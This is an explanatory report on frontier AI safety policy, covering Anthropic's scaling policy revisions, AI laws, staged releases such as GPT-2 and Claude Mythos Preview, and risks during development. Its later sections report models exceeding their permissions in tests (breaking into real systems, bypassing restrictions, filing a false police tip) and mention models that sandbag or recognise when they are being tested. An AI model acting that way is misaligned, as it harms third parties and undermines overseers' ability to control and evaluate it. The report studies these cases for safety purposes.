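The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Most of the stricter measures, including security against theft by most state hackers, are now recommendations. Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates, which the company calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". Every three to six months, a Risk Report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that only its own staff use, and explains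 why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about models with harmful goals of their own in eight numbered claims, and Claude itself reviews the assessment.

Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two circumstances. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it must then do at least as well. Neither applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, the case that worries Anthropic most.

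### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Some critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding and then withdrew it when it became inconvenient. Employees may have joined the company because of the commitment, and lawmakers may have felt less need to write rules. Anthropic could point to the exception in the footnote, but it had done little to correct that impression. Some critics also argue that the original promise was stronger than the company now suggests.

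Anthropic changed the promise before releasing any model that would have broken it. That makes little difference to someone who had relied on the promise, because a commitment that a company can withdraw before it becomes hard to keep is closer to a statement of current intentions. The complaint seems justified with respect to the impression the public was given, even if the company followed the wording of its policy.

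Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but later became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would mean falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, as it did. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

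They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A report admitting high risk would attract much less attention than a pause, which would have alarmed the public and perhaps governments. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra disclosure. They suggest some promises that Anthropic could easily have made without waiting for rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

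Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards, which the company could relax if its rivals were careless. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which the company strengthens if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to the same safeguards when all the companies know what the others are doing. When they don't, the new policy is less cautious and favours carrying on.

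### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it stated more clearly that it could pause whenever it saw fit. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

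The July revision also changed the threshold for automated research. This threshold matters because AI that speeds up its own development could bring all the other dangers sooner. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also declare the threshold crossed if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, so progress at twice that rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

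Since July, the comparison has also included the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI has brought it back to that pace. AI would then have doubled the speed of research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that progress in this case might continue at a steady rate. The argument is reasonable, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

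In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. In Anthropic's example, that factor would multiply effective compute by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 for a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

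On 10 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A forecast is a sensible basis, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress appears in test scores. But Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

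The declaration did not require a pause. The policy requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its important AI development, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and have an outsider review its reports on this work. Anthropic also has to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to find them, a standard it had already met for its biological filters in October.

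*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. After training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. If it trained such a model every two months, its researchers would be without the newest one for slightly less than a quarter of the time. The wait could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

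These steps weaken the argument that a company in a race cannot slow down by itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can rely less on a voluntary pause than on a condition set in advance, because the company's leaders can end the pause when they like. The pause also may not have cost Anthropic much. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

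### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

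Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews a written argument that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model externally. For the most advanced levels of AI research ability, that version extended the review to large-scale use by the company's own staff. In an earlier version that year, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

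So all three companies have made at least some of their safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour. OpenAI's framework covers hacking, which matters for the hospital example, but Anthropic's has no separate threshold for it. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped references to cyber operations without explanation.

### What the law adds

A law can bind every developer at once, which addresses Anthropic's main objection to acting alone. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies ways to check the companies'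 claims.

SB 53 gives an if-then commitment some legal force, because a company that publishes a condition in its framework and then ignores it is breaking the law. It also gives the company a reason to keep the framework vague. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so violating its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily violate SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm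 Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, with the requirement starting in 2028.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Developers do not need a licence to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that they restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and to fine them if they refuse.

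| Measure | What it adds | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reports | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with yearly audits | No |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties to test models and reduce risks | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model, but release needs no prior approval |
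| Executive Order 14409 | Early government access | No, it is voluntary |
| White House Accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | No, it is voluntary |

Penalties also differ widely. Fines go up to $1 million in California and, for a first violation, in New York. That is 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company. The power to withdraw a model has little effect once people have downloaded its weights.

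### The executive order and the Accord

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up classified government tests of how well AI models can hack. If a model scores high enough, the government asks the developer for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government can only invite developers to take part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed the testing framework by their August deadline.

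Thirty days could be useful if agencies spend them repairing the flaws a model finds. The order is weaker as a condition for release, since developers can decline to take part, and those that do take part still decide for themselves whether to release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends independent assessments by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, and public criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

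On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before common standards exist. The deadlines make it easy to check whether the companies have met their commitments, but a company could form a safety team on time without giving it any power over a launch.

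Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law that would make some of these voluntary steps mandatory. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and govern the pace of development more generally. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they obey the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about states and liability but considers Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that made every developer match Anthropic would still leave too much risk.

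### Signs of a weak condition

Vagueness is the easiest weakness to spot in a threshold, but precise thresholds can also fail. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and honest experts could disagree about whether a model does. A vague threshold does less damage if the safeguard applies whenever the company can't show that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic's early tests for dangerous autonomy were more precise, using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. But by October 2024 the company had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and the best models now finish much longer tasks.

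Outsiders find it harder to judge a company's grading of itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both criteria, although the trust can now request a review in other cases. METR's work suggests that these reviews are useful. With access to the private report, it concluded that the public version understated how much AI research had sped up. As with an ethics office, an assessor should ask whether anyone outside the team launching the model has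 ever used the condition to stop a release.

The timing of revisions can reveal the most. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic dropped the requirement that its ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it activated ASL-3. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of replacing an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out had become more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, along with the requirement to make a full case for safety once a model crossed it. Anthropic had an argument for each change. In 2025, for example, it reasoned that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a model's filters than to steal its weights. The arguments may be right, but a company trying to avoid its own conditions would have revised its policy at the same times.

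A notice period would help outsiders tell the difference. Anthropic promises to publish each revision no later than the day it takes effect, which leaves no time for anyone to object. It could instead apply stricter rules immediately and wait three months before applying looser ones. The February 2026 rewrite would then have taken effect in late May, and Anthropic would have had to judge any model it released before then by the old threshold.

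## Deciding how to release a system whose harms are uncertain

A company can meet every condition it set in advance and still not know whether its new model is safe. It then has to decide who gets the model and in what form, and some of those decisions are much easier to reverse than others.

### Which releases a company can reverse

| Option | Who can use the model | What the company can take back |
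|---|---|---|
| Full release, with published weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing |
| Full release, on the company's own servers | Any customer | Access, but not what customers have already done |
| Staged release | A growing group, or everyone but with weaker versions first | Any stage that runs on the company's servers, but no stage with published weights |
| Vetted users only | Organisations the company has checked | Access, but not what those users have learned |
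| No release | The company's own staff | Staff access, but not harm that has already spread outside |

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its new hosted model, Claude Fable 5, within days. The American government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using the model, and the order also affected Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026).

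Nobody could have done the same with published weights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in British AI policy. A company that publishes weights also loses control of the safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. This safeguard worked well, but AISI found that it might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has the weights.

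### What a passed test tells

Suppose that 5% of systems of a certain kind are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them and passes 10. Of the 950 safe systems, it flags 190 and passes 760. So 10 of the 770 systems that pass are dangerous, which means a system that passes has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous.

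If the test catches only half of the dangerous systems, 25 of them pass along with the 760 safe ones, and a system that passes still has a 3.2% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the company's limit is 2%, which is about right if missing a danger would be fifty times as bad as taking a needless precaution. The company could then release a system that passed the better test, but not one that had passed only the weaker test. To meet the limit, the test has to catch at least 69% of the dangerous systems.

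The company may not know which of these tests it has. The better one flags 23% of all systems and the weaker one 21.5%, so the share of systems flagged hardly distinguishes them. Testers can learn more by building models with a known fault and checking whether the test finds it. AISI did something similar when it compared ten methods for catching models that deliberately underperform. How well a test works can also change, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

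A second test helps only if it catches dangerous systems that the first one missed. If it is just as accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only 2 of the 10 remaining dangerous systems pass, along with 608 safe ones, and the chance that a system passing both is dangerous falls to 0.3%. But if those 10 passed because they recognised that they were being tested, they may well do so again. The second test would then remove only safe systems, and the chance would rise to 1.6%.

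The limit depends on the form of release, because a wider or less reversible release can do more damage. The losses in the table are invented and scaled so that a needless precaution counts as a loss of 1.

| Form of release | Loss if the system is dangerous | Highest acceptable chance | Pass on the better test (1.3%) | Pass on the weaker test (3.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | 5 | 16.7% | Release | Release |
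| Everyone, on the company's servers | 50 | 2% | Release | Hold back |
| Published weights | 500 | 0.2% | Hold back | Hold back |

So a company with a doubtful test result can often still release the model to fewer people. But a system that the better test has flagged has a 17.4% chance of being dangerous, which is slightly too high even for vetted users.

### GPT-2, released in stages

The best-known early decision of this kind concerned GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that it would hold back the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

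OpenAI published the weights of four versions, starting with the smallest. The February version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI followed it with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

Meanwhile, a few universities studied the larger versions, and OpenAI summarised their findings in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019). Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's writing an average credibility of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too unreliable to use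 alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that nobody could check its claims without the model. The delay was also easy to get around. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing. People could therefore get a copy elsewhere for roughly the last two months of the delay.

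The fear was reasonable. In October 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments for a public consultation on health insurance in Idaho, more than half of all those it received. Weiss reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) that volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. He did this as research and withdrew the comments, but someone else might have left them in.

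The lack of misuse doesn't show that staging prevented it, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The nine months did produce some knowledge about detection and persuasion, with fairly minor downsides. But OpenAI couldn't take back a model once it was released, so if the May release had gone badly, it could only have cancelled the later ones. Readers also had no obvious way to use the time to protect themselves, because a software update can't make people better at spotting false articles.

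### Claude Mythos Preview, limited to defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The danger this time was hacking, and the evidence was much stronger. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the internet. The thousand runs that turned up this flaw and several dozen other findings in OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

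Mythos Preview could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. It turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Company engineers with no formal training in security asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by its ability to combine several steps into a complete attack. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for these abilities, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer with no interest in hacking could produce a similar model.

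AISI tested the model independently, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving quickly. In the tests, the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. That is only partly reassuring, because many hospitals do not have well-defended networks.

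Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorganChase among the partners. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

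### Whether the caution was marketing

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity, as OpenAI's critics said in 2019. The software developer Simon Willison made the same point on the day of the announcement but thought the caution was justified. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also cited maintainers of Linux and other widely used software who had recently begun receiving accurate AI-assisted reports of flaws, after earlier ones had mostly been worthless.

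Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws because more than 99% of them were still unrepaired. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, and promised to release the document later. If the document matches the hash, outsiders will know that Anthropic had it when it published the hash. This is a useful way to make a secret claim testable, though outsiders can't check it until months after the release decision.

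The research organisation Epoch AI later compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

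Anthropic had good reason to worry about exploits, regardless of how much it gained from the publicity. Money probably contributed as much as the model did to some of its claims about finding flaws.

### How long the restriction held

By early May, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Some people concluded from this that Mythos Preview had never been special. Epoch AI found that several comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the version that partners received scored well ahead of GPT-5.5. No disaster followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which is weak evidence that a model known to be less capable than Mythos Preview at writing exploits was safe enough to release.

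Models that anyone can download take longer to catch up. AISI found that recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the more recent gap applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would reach its level between August and November 2026, or somewhat later if it was unusually far ahead of the trend. Anthropic's decision could therefore give defenders several months at most.

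In the meantime, Anthropic widened access, adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries in June. Davison's (2026) *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* reports that the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws by then. Anthropic also released the Claude Fable models to the public, with safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and biologists can apply for the version with fewer restrictions.

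The public now has a model considerably more capable than the one Anthropic withheld in April, and only the filters prevent ordinary users from using its hacking ability. On one test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3%, though the scores are comparable only if Anthropic has kept the same tasks. Releasing the model with filters can be reasonable if they work, since people get most of the benefit. If someone finds a reliable way past them, the danger will be larger than it was in April, though Anthropic can then correct the filters or withdraw the model.

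### Whether defenders used the time

In November, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 37,966 findings from Anthropic, of which maintainers had marked only 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings, while the number of fixes had risen by 15. Poireault (2026) brought the count to a wider audience of security professionals in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

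The count probably makes the programme look worse than it was. A company such as Microsoft can fix its own products without the fix appearing in Anthropic's list, and the rise in recorded flaws at large organisations suggests that partners made many such fixes. Some findings were duplicates or mistakes. Even so, thousands of serious flaws may remain unfixed in software that volunteers maintain, and a list of them would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

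Anthropic's budget may have contributed to the imbalance. The company offered $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model can propose repairs as well as find flaws, but people still have to check that each repair works and doesn't break something else. Curl's lead maintainer was already spending hours a day on AI-written reports before Glasswing began. Giving maintainers more money would probably have done more good than searching for more flaws.

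The flaws found in October 2026 in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, are a more encouraging case. Researchers auditing it with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws and reported them to its developers, who released emergency repairs on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

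By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). Defenders seem to have gained from finding the flaws first, because if criminals had found them, the repairs would have come only after the break-ins began.

This success supports the general idea that defenders benefit from having capable AI before attackers do, or at least from using it sooner. It doesn't vindicate Glasswing itself, because the researchers used other companies' models. It also shows how briefly defenders may keep their advantage. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits before most people had installed the patch. The BBC has staff who can restrict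 a website within hours, but a small clinic may not learn for weeks that it needs an update.

For a company planning a limited release, this suggests choosing partners by how many flaws they can fix as well as how well they can keep a secret. The company should also track repairs from the start. If the number of open flaws keeps growing, more time alone won't help much, and the company should pay for repair work before it widens access. The government's voluntary 30-day early access under Executive Order 14409 will face the same difficulty.

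### Harm before public release

Danger can begin before release, although all of these decisions treat release as its starting point. In 2026, several AI systems took unauthorised actions affecting real computers and people while their makers or government testers were still working with them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during the company's tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly, and the models were connected to the real internet. They were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, which testers commonly remove to measure a model's full ability.

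In one case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the following month and discovered the break-in only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. A review held just before the release could have approved or rejected the model without anyone knowing about the break-in.

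Less dramatic cases can escape notice too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups them into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on what the model could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

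Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model from logging in, buying things or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. On 18 July the model filled in a police form asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it might have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the message as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

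Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so a stricter release decision would not have prevented the harm, which came from an incomplete instruction and a live internet connection. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident its monitoring will catch such behaviour.

Government testers have had the same problem. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and redesigned some of them. By October it could resume most of its work.

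On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concluded more broadly that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The House of Commons committee similarly counts weak controls on training and internal use among the gaps in British policy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run in which a leading model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

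A developer can also apply the reasoning about release to these earlier steps. Before connecting a model to the internet, it can ask what the model could damage, whether anyone would notice in time, and how much less it would learn by running the test offline. A test of example tasks on random web pages would have worked nearly as well with saved copies of the pages. A test of whether a model can attack a live network is harder to reproduce offline, and a mistake does more damage, so someone who can stop the test needs to watch it.
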